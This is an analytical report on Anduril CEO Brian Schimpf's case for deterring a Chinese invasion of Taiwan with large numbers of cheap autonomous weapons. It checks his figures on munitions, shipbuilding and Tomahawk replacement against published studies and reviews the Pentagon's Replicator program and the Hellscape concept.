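# Brian Schimpf on military competition with China and deterrence through large numbers of autonomous weapons

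## Who is Brian Schimpf, and why does Schimpf say the United States is falling behind China?

Brian Schimpf is an American engineer and the chief executive of Anduril Industries, a weapons company he co-founded in 2017. He went straight from Cornell University to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, and spent about a decade there, rising to director of engineering. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) describes him as a self-identified Democrat who has run the company from the start but is far less famous than his co-founder Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus virtual-reality headset. Schimpf argues that the United States is losing ground to China because it buys expensive weapons slowly and in small numbers. He wants it to add large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, which he thinks would also help deter a war over Taiwan.

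Schimpf, Luckey, Matt Grimm and Trae Stephens, a partner at the investment firm Founders Fund, launched Anduril in June 2017. Its first product was Sentry, a solar-powered surveillance tower for the US border. The software behind Sentry grew into Lattice, which combines sensor data and directs groups of autonomous systems. Anduril now also makes drones, missiles and underwater vehicles. The company took in $2.2 billion in 2025 and expects $4.3 billion in 2026, but is not yet profitable. Investors valued it at $61 billion in 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the 'new normal'*). Anduril sells the kind of weapon that Schimpf says the Pentagon should buy, so he stands to gain if the Pentagon agrees. He made the case at most length in two conversations with Anduril investors: *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf,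 2025) and Lux Capital's *The future of defense manufacturing with Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf*.

Schimpf uses "exquisite system" to mean a very capable and costly weapon that is slow to build and hard to replace, such as an aircraft carrier. Attritable systems are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many of them. One example is LUCAS, an American copy of Iran's Shahed drone. It costs about $35,000 and flies roughly 500 miles, but carries a warhead of only 40 pounds, according to *Last Rounds?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. An autonomous system carries out a task without a person steering it. Schimpf's example is a team of drones that a commander sends to find ships in some stretch of sea. The drones choose their own routes, and if the enemy shoots some down, the rest divide up the work. A weapon can be cheap or autonomous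 without being both, but Schimpf wants both because a military that needs a crew for every machine cannot operate very many machines.

### Few systems, slowly replaced

Schimpf told a House subcommittee in September 2023 that American military power is "overly reliant upon small numbers of exquisite systems" that industry cannot build quickly or in quantity, though he accepted that the military needs some of them (*Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, 2023). In July 2024, in Axios' *Anduril CEO*, he called the military "addicted" to these systems and blamed this for rising costs, longer waits and an industry concentrated in too few companies.

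On ships, at least, the evidence supports Schimpf. In *Conflict in the Western Pacific and the Defense Industrial Base*, a December 2024 briefing for the House committee on China, Cancian, Cancian and colleagues estimated that the United States would lose two of its 11 aircraft carriers and 15 of its 96 large surface warships in a war over Taiwan. At full capacity, American yards finish one carrier every four years and three large surface warships a year. Cancian and colleagues say replacing the lost carriers would take 40 years and the surface warships 15, but they don't show how they got these figures. Dividing the losses by the production rates gives eight years and five. Even if these lower figures are right, the navy would have to fight with the ships it had when the war began.

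New weapons also take a long time to arrive. Schimpf told George that a missile takes about 12 years to go from concept to fielding. Two months earlier, he had told Lux Capital that 12 years was "record speed" and that the normal cycle is 10 to 15 years. He gave no source either time, so the number is best read as an insider's estimate. It applies to new designs. Buying more missiles of an existing design is faster but still takes years. CSIS estimates that about 52 months pass between a budget proposal and delivery of the last missile in the batch.

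Schimpf blames much of the delay on how the Pentagon pays contractors. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers a company's costs and adds a profit. He tells George that the profit is a fixed percentage of the costs. At 10 percent, a program that costs $100 million earns the company $10 million, and if the costs double, so does the profit. He calls this "cost plus fixed fee," but a fixed fee is a sum the two sides agree on at the outset. If costs doubled under a true fixed fee, the profit would stay at $10 million and fall from 10 to 5 percent of costs. US procurement law forbids contracts that set profit as a percentage of costs.

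The incentive still exists, but it is weaker. The government pays for engineers and buildings during the extra years, the contractor risks little of its own money, and a high cost on one contract can become the starting point for negotiating the next. Anduril instead pays for much of its own development and, as Schimpf told Lux Capital, makes no money until the product works.

### The pace of testing

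Asked how China compares, Schimpf told George that China runs hundreds of tests of hypersonic weapons a year and the United States runs four. He called this the "single best stat." Hypersonic weapons fly and maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound.

The comparison probably goes back to General John Hyten, who was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2021. According to Breaking Defense's *'Hundreds' Of China Hypersonic Tests Vs. 9 US*, Hyten said "hundreds," but over five years, against nine American tests in the same period. That is between 40 and 200 Chinese tests a year, so Schimpf's version very likely inflates the Chinese rate. His American number is, if anything, too high for those years, since nine tests in five years is fewer than two a year. The American pace then picked up. Sandboxx counted 21 publicly disclosed American tests between April 2010 and July 2022,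 and at least half of the ten successes came in the last 11 months of that period. Bugos (2022), in *China Showcases Hypersonic Weapon Near Taiwan, U.S. Tests*, reported tests of four different prototypes in a single summer. Hyten's totals still imply a ratio of more than 20 to one, though the Chinese figure is one official's round number.

This gap worries Schimpf more than any shortage. He told George that the pace of iteration, meaning how often engineers build something, test it and change it, probably determines success over 20 or 30 years more than anything else. In his view, the American system's slowness reinforces itself. Because tests are rare, each one has to go well, so engineers prepare for longer. That makes each test more expensive, and the military can then afford fewer of them. Schimpf compares this to software companies that used to release one version a year and crammed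 everything into it, which badly hurt quality.

Hyten's examples fit this account. Thirteen launches in the early American spy-satellite program failed within about 18 months, and the fourteenth worked. After the first American hypersonic test failed, officials investigated for two years. The second test also failed, and they canceled the program. The number of tests is a crude measure of what engineers learn, and it does not show whose weapons are better. But Schimpf's ranking makes sense if the mechanism is real, because money can refill a stockpile within a few years, while a country that learns more slowly falls further behind each year.

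### Stockpiles and shipyards

Schimpf told both investors that in war games of a conflict with China, the United States runs out of key munitions after about eight days. He conceded to George that such games are all "questionable in their own ways," and did not say which games he meant.

The nearest match is a series of CSIS war games, set in 2026, in which China invades Taiwan and the United States and Japan defend it. Two or three players commanded each side. Nothing could reach Taiwan once the fighting began, and American bombers had to fire from beyond the range of Chinese air defenses, so the players relied heavily on two missiles. The Maritime Executive reports that American forces used up the LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile, in less than a week in every game. The JASSM, a cruise missile that aircraft fire mainly at targets on land, lasted until day nine on average, close to Schimpf's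 figure of eight days.

But accounts of the series differ. Seth Jones of CSIS says in Washington Examiner's *A disarming prospect* that both the LRASM and the extended-range JASSM run out within the first week. Cancian and colleagues agree about the LRASM, which they say lasts three to seven days, but they say the extended-range JASSM lasts about 30 days. They appear to use stocks projected for 2028, which may explain some of the difference.

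So eight days is a fair figure only for a few preferred missiles, not for American munitions in general. In the briefing's table, the players fired few of their 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles because the ships that carry them stayed mostly out of range until the fourth week. Despite running short, the coalition repelled the invasion, as Defense Daily notes.

Weapons stocks matter because factories cannot catch up during a short war. Schimpf points out that American industry had been supplying allies for about two years before the country entered the Second World War, and he thinks Russia needed about as long to retool after invading Ukraine. He says stocks are thin because the Pentagon planned for wars that end in days, like the Gulf War. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* gives largely the same explanation and adds causes that have little to do with cost-plus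 contracts. After the Cold War, the number of prime contractors, the large companies that hold the main weapons contracts, fell from 51 to five, and the remaining companies cut their spare capacity. The armed services also tend to favor ships and aircraft over missiles when money is tight, because a ship is visible for 30 years while a missile sits in a bunker.

The widest gap Schimpf cites is in shipbuilding. He told Lux Capital that "some of the estimates" give China 250 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, and that the real gap is probably larger. Cancian and colleagues put it at 230 times, citing an article by Jones. The ratio compares how much the two countries' shipyards could build, including merchant ships. It doesn't measure the relative strength of the two navies, and the gap would matter much more in a war lasting years than in one lasting weeks.

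### The Tomahawk calculation

At a conference in June 2026, Schimpf said the United States had fired roughly 850 Tomahawk missiles in four weeks of war with Iran and had been replacing them at about 90 a year. By those figures, four weeks of fighting used more than nine years of supply.

The 850 figure is sound. The Washington Post reported it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried the report, and CBS News' *U.S. Tomahawks are being used in Iran war* confirmed it through its own source. The total later passed 1,000, according to CSIS, before a ceasefire stopped the campaign after 39 days. Schimpf had been much less accurate a month earlier, when he told Garfinkle that "we shot a decade of production in about three days", since firing that many took about four weeks.

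The figure of 90 is also real, but it measures purchases. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* puts average American orders over roughly the past decade at 86 a year, and recent production at under 200. Park, in *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, expected the Navy to receive 110 in fiscal year 2026. Stone and Ljunggren (2026), in *US awards Raytheon $22.9 billion deal to boost Tomahawk output*, report that Raytheon, the manufacturer, was making 60 a year. The answer depends heavily on which of these figures is used in the calculation.

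| Missiles a year | What the number measures | Time to replace 850 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Raytheon's output, from Stone and Ljunggren | 14 years |
| 86 | Average US orders, from CSIS | 10 years |
| 90 | Schimpf's replacement rate | 9.4 years |
| 110 | Navy deliveries due in fiscal 2026, from Park | 8 years |
| Under 200 | Recent production, from CSIS | More than 4 years |
| 1,000 | Output planned under the new contract | 10 months |

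The last row refers to a seven-year, $22.9 billion contract that Raytheon won in August 2026, which should take production above 1,000 a year. Deliveries in the first half of 2026 were already three times those of the first half of 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon delivers 10,000th Tomahawk to U.S. Navy, speeds up production* (2026). In May, before the contract, CSIS expected that by late 2030 the Navy would have replaced the missiles it fired at Iran. That is a long wait, but about half as long as Schimpf's calculation implies.

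CSIS also attributes Raytheon's low Tomahawk output to years of small Pentagon orders. Schimpf's example therefore reflects the government's buying decisions at least as much as the capacity of American factories. CBS News, citing Pentagon budget documents, gives a theoretical maximum of 2,330 missiles a year, but that is hard to reconcile with a contract that allows seven years and $22.9 billion to expand production to somewhere above 1,000 a year.

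The Tomahawk shortage is also an imperfect guide to which missiles would run short in a war over Taiwan. CSIS found that American forces fired few or no long-range anti-ship missiles at Iran, so the war did little to reduce the stock of LRASMs, which run out first in the war games. American forces did fire about 1,100 JASSMs, but large earlier orders should restore that stock within about a year.

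### Where the United States still leads

Nearly all of Schimpf's figures are about quantity and speed, and China looks weaker on other measures. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) notes that the United States has considerable nuclear superiority and that recent purges raise doubts about how ready China's forces are. American forces have also been fighting in Iran, Venezuela and the Red Sea, by most accounts well, while China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and did badly.

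Submarines may be the most important American lead around Taiwan. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick concluded from a war game for the House committee on China that submarines and bombers give the United States a "unique and asymmetric advantage." In the same game, the United States ran out of preferred munitions in the early days. American submarines also did well in the CSIS series, where Cancian and colleagues put the losses at three of 53 attack submarines.

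This complicates Schimpf's argument but doesn't defeat it. Attack submarines are among the most complex and expensive weapons, and American yards build fewer than two a year. So the clearest American advantage comes from the kind of system he thinks the military relies on too much. He can reply that his testimony never asked Congress to give up such systems, and that their cheaper counterparts are in short supply. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* includes uncrewed underwater vehicles among the weapons that the United States has too few of for a long war.

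## How are large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons meant to deter an attack on Taiwan?

Schimpf begins his case for mass (the number of systems a military can field, position in advance and replace after losses) with the weakness of large ships. In November 2024 he told Lux Capital that three changes in technology have made most older ways of fighting very hard. First, long-range weapons have spread. Perhaps ten militaries had them in the early 2000s, and now Iran supplies its partners with cheap drones that fly hundreds of miles. Second, sensors have become so common that a ship can hardly hide. Third, networks combine the sensors' data into one picture, so whoever finds a ship can pass its position to whoever can hit it.

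Even if its defenses worked, a destroyer near Taiwan might then fire every missile it carries just to protect itself, and Schimpf asks what the point of sending it would be. He proposes spreading the force across so many small systems that China cannot destroy them all, and making each one so cheap that it isn't worth shooting down with an interceptor missile. China may see everything, he says, but then it has to deal with "200,000 things," though he gives no basis for that number. The aim is to leave Chinese leaders so unsure of winning that they never attack Taiwan.

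Schimpf told the House subcommittee in 2023 that deterrence depends on how many systems the military can field, how fast it can replace them and how many it has in position beforehand. It also has to show China that it has this capacity. In 2025 he told George that being ready for a long war is by itself probably one of the best deterrents the United States could have, presumably because China could no longer plan on outlasting it. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also argues that the United States must show China it is prepared to win a high-intensity war.

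Schimpf's claims about sensors and networks are less likely to hold in wartime than he suggests. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect China to open an invasion by attacking satellites, cutting networks and jamming navigation signals. China would then hide its most valuable ships among decoys and militia boats. The fleet would still be fairly easy to find, but picking out a particular ship might be impossible. Taiwan also needs sensors to miss some things, because its drone crews would be hiding from China in cities and forests.

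### Why mass needs autonomy

A person with a joystick still flies each Predator, a large American military drone, and Schimpf told George that this doesn't scale. A thousand drones flown that way would need a thousand pilots, and more to cover shifts. Each drone would also need a radio link that the enemy could jam. One operator can handle several autonomous drones, which can keep operating if the link fails.

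Defense has the same staffing problem. Schimpf says shooting down drones often takes three people, one each at the radar, the camera and the weapon. Lattice is meant to work out which objects are threats and suggest responses. On an attacking aircraft, the software has to choose a route, judge whether the enemy can see the aircraft and decide where to point its sensors.

Schimpf says that the commander who uses a weapon must stay accountable for its effects, and he describes drones that request a person's approval before they attack. Heavy jamming may block that request. Pettyjohn and Campbell would send long-range drones into a set area with orders to attack any ship they meet, so people make the decision before launch. For shorter ranges, they point to a Ukrainian method in which the operator picks a target on a screen and the drone keeps going even if the link breaks. A person is therefore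 likely to have less control over each strike at longer ranges.

### The arithmetic of saturation

Josh Wolfe, who interviewed Schimpf for Lux Capital, gave a rough example from memory. A ship with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defense system, fires two interceptors at every incoming missile. If it carries 28 interceptors, it runs out after 14 missiles, and the fifteenth gets through. At the same rate, if the ship carried 56 interceptors, the attacker would need 29 missiles instead of 15 to get one through.

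The example assumes that two interceptors always stop a missile. If each instead had an independent 70 percent chance of hitting, both would miss 9 percent of the time, and on average about 1.3 of the first 14 missiles would get through. The ship could engage 28 missiles by firing one interceptor at each, but about eight would get through. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* describes the same trade-off for American forces: firing fewer interceptors at each missile conserves interceptors but leads to more damage and casualties.

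The costs also favor the attacker, at least for now. A defender who fires two interceptors at a $35,000 LUCAS drone spends more than the attacker unless each interceptor costs less than $17,500. A warship's long-range interceptors cost far more. Assuming they cost $2 million each, firing two at each of 14 drones would cost $56 million, while the drones would cost $490,000. Spending $56 million to save a destroyer worth about $2 billion is still worthwhile, but the ship could run out of interceptors, which is a bigger problem than their cost.

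Cheaper interceptors would narrow the cost gap. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe the Surveyor, a $15,000 interceptor drone that has shot down thousands of Russian attack drones over Ukraine. They also recommend a laser-guided rocket that can hit drones and costs $15,000 to $20,000. Two of either would cost about as much as one LUCAS. Both have short ranges, so a ship would have little time to use them. Still, nothing suggests that China could not build similar weapons. Schimpf's claim that cheap drones are "uneconomic targets" holds for today's large interceptors but may not stay true.

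China can also use large numbers of weapons to overwhelm defenses. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese ballistic missiles to saturate Taiwan's defenses quickly, and advise Taiwan to hide and protect its forces during the first bombardment instead of trying to stop it. American bases have a similar problem. The Heritage Foundation estimates that at current production rates, the United States would need 29 to 86 years to build the interceptor stocks it recommends.

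The argument holds even if China can build more drones, because the two sides have different tasks. China can wreck airfields from a distance, but to take Taiwan it has to move an army across about 170 kilometers of water. The defenders have to stop the transport ships, which are large, few and slow to replace. Large numbers of cheap weapons therefore help the side trying to prevent a crossing more than the side attempting one.

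### Denial and punishment

Schimpf relies mostly on deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with harm that outweighs the gains. An exchange at the 2023 hearing shows why this matters.

Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee before which Schimpf testified, said Xi Jinping might accept the loss of China's whole navy if he got Taiwan in return. If Gallagher is right, the threat of losing ships is a weak deterrent unless they would be sunk before landing enough troops to take the island, because Xi would then lose the navy without gaining Taiwan.

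Stopping an invasion wouldn't require sinking China's whole navy. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the roughly 156,000 that the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. China plans to add civilian ships, but it first needs to secure a landing area where they can unload. Until then, its landing ships would have to cross repeatedly, so China would also lose the loads that each ship sunk on the first day would have carried later.

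In June 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz blocked during the Iran conflict, Schimpf gave another reason to doubt deterrence by punishment. He said it was "essentially impossible to inflict economic pain on China without catastrophic economic pain" at home, as Lazarus reports. If so, Chinese leaders have little reason to believe the United States would impose a trade embargo, and deterrence depends more on military denial.

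"Essentially impossible" is too strong, though, because a threat that would hurt both sides can still deter, as nuclear threats do. A war over Taiwan would also destroy much trade whatever Washington did. Schimpf told Lux Capital that an invasion would probably cut GDP by 30 to 40 percent and cause a worldwide depression, though he gave no source. An embargo during such a war would add less to American losses than one in peacetime. Chinese leaders may fear the economic damage of a war even if the United States never threatens to add to it.

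Cheap drones are also poorly suited to countering some kinds of pressure. CSIS's *Report Launch*, a July 2025 event on 26 rounds of a war game, described a blockade that begins with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships bound for Taiwan. Drones with orders to attack any ship in an area could sink the merchant ships that Taiwan needs.

### How many ships could drones stop?

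The proposal closest to Schimpf's argument is Hellscape, which would fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed weapons. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to make Chinese forces in the strait "utterly miserable" and give other forces time to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell adapt the idea into a plan for Taiwan's own military to use tens of thousands of drones.

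The proposed defense would begin about 80 kilometers from Taiwan's coast. Long-range drones, explosive boats, underwater vehicles and some cruise missiles would attack the invading fleet there, damaging ships and using up their interceptors. Between 40 and 5 kilometers from shore, mines would slow the smaller landing craft while groups of 15 to 20 drones attacked them from several directions. The landing craft would take about ten minutes to cross the last 5 kilometers, under fire from small drones, rockets and short-range missiles. Any troops who reached the beach would face more mines and drones.

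Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that one raid in the outer zone by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoons (American anti-ship cruise missiles), all flying without GPS, would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three.

At the price of a LUCAS, 100 drones would cost $3.5 million. Even with a success rate of 2 or 3 percent, that is a cheap $1.2 million to $1.8 million for each ship hit. But Pettyjohn and Campbell want a warhead of at least 110 pounds, nearly three times as heavy as the one on LUCAS, so a suitable drone might cost more. Even the heavier warhead would probably disable a ship temporarily rather than sink it. China has more than 140 major surface warships besides its transports, so Taiwan would need to launch many such raids while Chinese aircraft hunted for its launchers.

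Two analysts calculated the estimate, and they say Taiwan should test and refine the plan. The CSIS invasion games do little to test it because the players relied heavily on expensive long-range missiles. Other researchers support the general idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* calls cheap, precise and expendable weapons the most viable way to deter China or deny it success. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a paper from the research organization RAND, say such weapons could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. Both are expert judgments, and neither establishes how many ships large numbers of these weapons would stop.

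#### Drones or more missiles?

In 2023, Gallagher asked why the military shouldn't simply buy more LRASMs, the long-range anti-ship missiles that Lockheed Martin already makes and that run out first in war games. Schimpf replied that he was "a huge fan of LRASM" and that the military needed more. He said autonomous systems could help find targets for the missiles and get the missiles within range. He admitted that the two kinds of weapon sometimes compete for the same scarce supplies, and said the answer was to expand capacity.

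The estimate supports buying both drones and missiles. Adding 50 missiles to 100 drones raises the number of damaged ships from two or three to about ten. The drones would contribute to that increase, because defenders busy with them would be less ready for the missiles. CSIS also recommends a mix of high-end and low-end weapons for Hellscape. The estimate casts doubt on the idea that cheap drones can replace good missiles, though Schimpf did not claim that they can.

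#### The problem of distance

Range is a more serious difficulty for an American version of the plan. Richard Jenkins, whose company Saildrone makes uncrewed boats, told the same hearing that the Western Pacific is 3,000 to 5,000 miles away, at least six times the range of a LUCAS. Pettyjohn and Campbell think Hellscape suits Taiwan better than the United States because American troops, unless they were on Taiwan, would need longer-range drones, which would cost more and so be fewer.

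Schimpf has partial answers to the problem of distance. He told Garfinkle that Anduril designed its Altius drone to launch from aircraft because American forces usually fight far from their bases. That extends the drone's reach, but the aircraft still has to fly close enough to launch it. The military could also store weapons near Taiwan before a war, as he and Gallagher both urged. In 2023 he also pointed to undersea vehicles, where he sees a huge American advantage. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) also argues that undersea drones could play a part in a Taiwan conflict. But greater range tends to require bigger machines, which are harder to buy by the thousand. The undersea drone that Anduril developed with Australia is the size of a school bus.

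Giving the weapons to Taiwan avoids much of this problem, but the plan then depends on what Taiwan buys and builds. In Semafor's *The startup with a plan to defend Taiwan* (2023), Anduril's Christian Brose described an invasion fleet sailing into batteries of missiles and "swarms of intelligent weapons." According to the article, Taiwan's military preferred fighter jets, frigates and submarines. Pettyjohn and Campbell found in 2026 that large, costly weapons still took most of its budget. They estimated that Taiwan makes 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, while its government's goal is 180,000 by 2028.

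### What the Black Sea shows

Schimpf's favorite evidence comes from Ukraine, where, he told Lux Capital, low-cost explosive boats had "taken out a third of the Black Sea fleet" and forced the rest to stay so far back that it hardly mattered. Pettyjohn and Campbell confirm that Ukrainian drone boats have sunk large Russian warships. But the boats did not do all of this alone, since Ukraine sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, with anti-ship missiles and used cruise missiles against ships in port.

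The campaign is good evidence that a country with almost no navy can keep a stronger navy away from its coast, but weaker evidence that it can stop an invasion. Ukraine had many months to improve its boats between attacks, while Taiwan might have days. A Chinese fleet would also cross in one large group, with fighters overhead and jammers and decoys around it. On the other hand, forcing Chinese transports to retreat would end the invasion, whereas Russian ships could retreat and keep launching missiles from a distance.

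Ukraine is weaker evidence that these weapons can deter an attack. Its drone boats came after Russia had invaded, so they show that denial worked during a war, but not that the prospect of it would have prevented one. By Schimpf's count, Russia had launched about 8,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine over roughly two years by late 2024, and Ukraine was still fighting. Large numbers of cheap weapons can do great damage without forcing a country to give in, which is another reason to prefer denial to punishment.

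### Would China be deterred?

Schimpf also thinks autonomous weapons deter because they put fewer Americans at risk. He told George that if the United States lowers its "political cost of engaging," an enemy has more reason to expect it to fight. The United States can also give the weapons to allies and keep its troops out of the fighting.

Critics of autonomous weapons worry that a government risking fewer lives may use force more readily, and that machines reacting in seconds leave leaders less time to stop a clash from growing. Schimpf himself expects automated operations to move much faster. He would reply that a more believable American response makes a Chinese attack less likely. That is plausible for weapons that wait near Taiwan and attack only an invasion fleet. But China can also send drones without risking its own people, and both governments might treat the loss of a few machines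 as minor until the clash had become serious. Troops can also deter because they are at risk. During the Cold War, the American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the deaths of its soldiers would very likely have brought the United States into a war. Losing drones does not create that commitment. The lower risk to American lives is the least convincing of Schimpf's reasons for thinking these weapons would deter China.

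Greggo, a former fellow at the think tank Defense Priorities, argued in Stars and Stripes that publicizing Hellscape could lead Beijing to attack sooner, because China may be ready by 2027 and would have little reason to wait for the United States to finish preparing. The objection applies to any announced military buildup, but it is strongest against weapons that take a decade to arrive. Cheap systems would shorten the dangerous period if the Pentagon could field them quickly. Schimpf similarly told Congress that buying them now would deter rivals tempted to strike before American industry could mobilize.

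*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton 2026), a US Naval War College study, examines Chinese reactions to Hellscape and to Replicator, the Pentagon's program to field thousands of systems cheap enough to lose in combat. China's defense ministry said that Americans who advocate Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell." Chinese military media said the plan would fail partly because Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived. Many Chinese military experts were less dismissive and accepted that large numbers of cheap drones would be important in future wars. Some thought the United States wanted to weaken China's resolve and force it to spend money on a response.

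These experts also proposed countermeasures, including better electronic warfare, attacks on American supply lines and lasers on ships. Lasers would most directly counter Schimpf's argument about numbers and cost, because each shot costs little and a ship can keep firing as long as it has power. Easton concludes that the Communist Party authorities are troubled by the ideas behind Hellscape and Replicator but are probably not convinced that the American efforts have succeeded.

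## What was Replicator, and what part did Schimpf and Anduril play in it?

Replicator was the Pentagon's attempt to start building the force Schimpf describes. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced on August 28, 2023, that the military would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by the end of August 2025 at the latest. Hicks said China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people," according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. She wanted to counter it with systems that were "small, smart, cheap, and many." Like Schimpf, she still saw a use for exquisite systems (Breaking Defense, 2023).

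Hicks also wanted Replicator to show the Pentagon a repeatable way to get from a working prototype to large orders. Many military projects end before reaching that stage. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, led the work, according to its *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023).

Replicator had no budget at first. In the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), Hicks said in September 2023 that "not all problems need new money" and promised not to ask for any in fiscal year 2024. But the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists $300 million that the Pentagon asked to shift from other programs, $200 million that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2024, and $500 million that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2025. These add up to the $1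 billion that officials planned for the first two years, according to Robertson's *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (2024). Albon's *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (2024) reports that the $200 million was far less than Hicks had predicted earlier in the month the bill was released.

A billion dollars would pay for 3,000 systems at about $330,000 each, which is more than nine times the price of a LUCAS drone. The plan was therefore affordable if most of the systems were small, but it left little money for large undersea vehicles because the budget also had to cover software.

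### What Schimpf told Congress

Schimpf testified to the House subcommittee three weeks after the announcement. Representative Patrick Ryan asked whether Replicator was the right bet. Schimpf said he absolutely believed that mass would be "the determining quality that really matters." Ryan also asked what Congress should push the Pentagon to do, and Schimpf said the key was funding. The Pentagon allocates its money years in advance, so it can't quickly move much of it to something new. Schimpf wanted Congress to provide flexible money for products that companies could deliver within 12 to 24 months.

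He also wanted the Pentagon to make fewer investments. It usually spread a pool of money across 40 of them, he said, which produced small experiments with "no scale and no impact." It had plenty of good technologies and would have to make hard choices among them.

With a few large bets, a bad one wastes more money. Schimpf's wider advice on buying weapons offers some protection against this. Companies would develop products at their own expense and enter them in contests, where the Pentagon would compare working products instead of written proposals. The winner would quickly get a production contract. The Pentagon would reopen the contest often, because a company has little reason to improve on a rival's missile if the rival is guaranteed the contract for 10, 20 or 30 years. Congress would tie appropriations to whether systems reached the troops, "not just do you have a plan to field in 5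 years."

Frequent contests conflict with manufacturers' desire for steady orders. Jim Taiclet, the chief executive of Lockheed Martin, told the same hearing that suppliers needed a production schedule lasting five to ten years. Most of their business is commercial, and without that certainty they would invest in that instead. Schimpf also wanted "predictable production" for winners, but he didn't say how long a winner could count on orders. The conflict is probably mild for a drone made from commercial parts and sharper for a missile whose rocket motor needs its own factory.

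### Jenkins's warning

Richard Jenkins of Saildrone agreed with Schimpf about money. He complained that the government often deliberates for 8 to 12 months and then wants delivery the next day, and he asked how big Replicator's budget was and how soon companies could know. But he also worried that if the Pentagon bought a lot of hardware quickly, it might not be "truly proven" and might be out of date within 12 months. Saildrone's boats had covered a million miles of open ocean, and the company was still learning every day. Jenkins said "we would have given you the wrong thing" if the government had ordered five new vessels five years earlier.

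Schimpf's contests would address part of this, since an immature product should lose. But a contest lasting a few weeks won't show how a year in salt water affects a boat. Jenkins also thought it would take one to two years of continuous operation to work out how to use such systems against an enemy.

Obsolescence is harder to avoid. The Pentagon planned to replace Replicator systems with new designs much sooner than it replaces ships or aircraft, so each outdated drone would waste less money. But Schimpf wants large numbers in position before a war, and a stockpile that deters one may sit unused for years. The military would have to keep paying to update or replace the drones, so keeping thousands of them ready would cost more than their purchase price.

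### What Anduril supplied

In an interview that the investment firm a16z posted in March 2024, Schimpf described Replicator as the closest thing he had seen to a free-market approach to defense innovation. The Pentagon would state what it needed and buy products already on the market, without paying for years of development. He said Anduril had several products that fit, but that nobody had officially announced any selections.

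Officials later confirmed two Anduril drones, the Altius-600 and the Ghost-X, as part of Replicator. They also confirmed AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then crashes into its target), and Performance Drone Works' C-100 drone. Anduril's Barracuda-500, a low-cost cruise missile, had a less certain place. It entered through the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle program, which also involved three other companies, according to Axios' *These drones made the Pentagon's cut for Replicator*.

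DIU also picked seven companies to supply software, including Anduril with Lattice. Press reports said Anduril's Dive-LD, a three-ton undersea vehicle, had been selected for Replicator too, but the Pentagon would say only that it had chosen some uncrewed maritime systems.

Anduril was one of Replicator's main known suppliers, providing air and software products and probably undersea ones. The amount it received is not public. More than 500 companies wanted to take part in the program.

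In November 2024, Schimpf was pleased with Replicator's progress. "They assessed what worked, are scaling it, and are moving out," he told Axios, adding that there was no five-year research program to work out what the military needed. This seems a fair description of how the Pentagon chose systems, but the claim about scaling was premature, because nine months later the military had far fewer systems than Hicks had promised.

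The advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the whole project, calling it a "mad dash for Silicon Valley's AI weapons." The term "AI weapons" fits the Switchblade 600 better than the Ghost-X, which is mainly a reconnaissance drone. Public Citizen accepted that companies could make war robots but asked whether they should, a question Schimpf's praise for the program's speed does not address. The Congressional Research Service raised a narrower concern: whether the Pentagon would follow its own rules on autonomous weapons. Outsiders could hardly check, since the Pentagon had not said what many of the systems were or how it would use them.

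### Hundreds instead of thousands

Before leaving office in January 2025, Hicks said Replicator was on track to reach its goal by the end of August, according to the Department of Defense. Replicator missed that goal. The Congressional Research Service cites a former defense official who said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by that summer. This is one person's rough figure, but the goal of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so even 900 would have been less than half.

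The Pentagon gave few details about what it was buying, citing operational security. Hicks said it would reveal more "at a time and place and manner of our choosing." Some members of Congress said they also had trouble getting information, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the lack of detail could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analyzed costs and capabilities. The Service also questioned whether the chosen systems had enough range for the Pacific and could handle its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general began looking into these matters in July 2024 and had not finished by January 2026.

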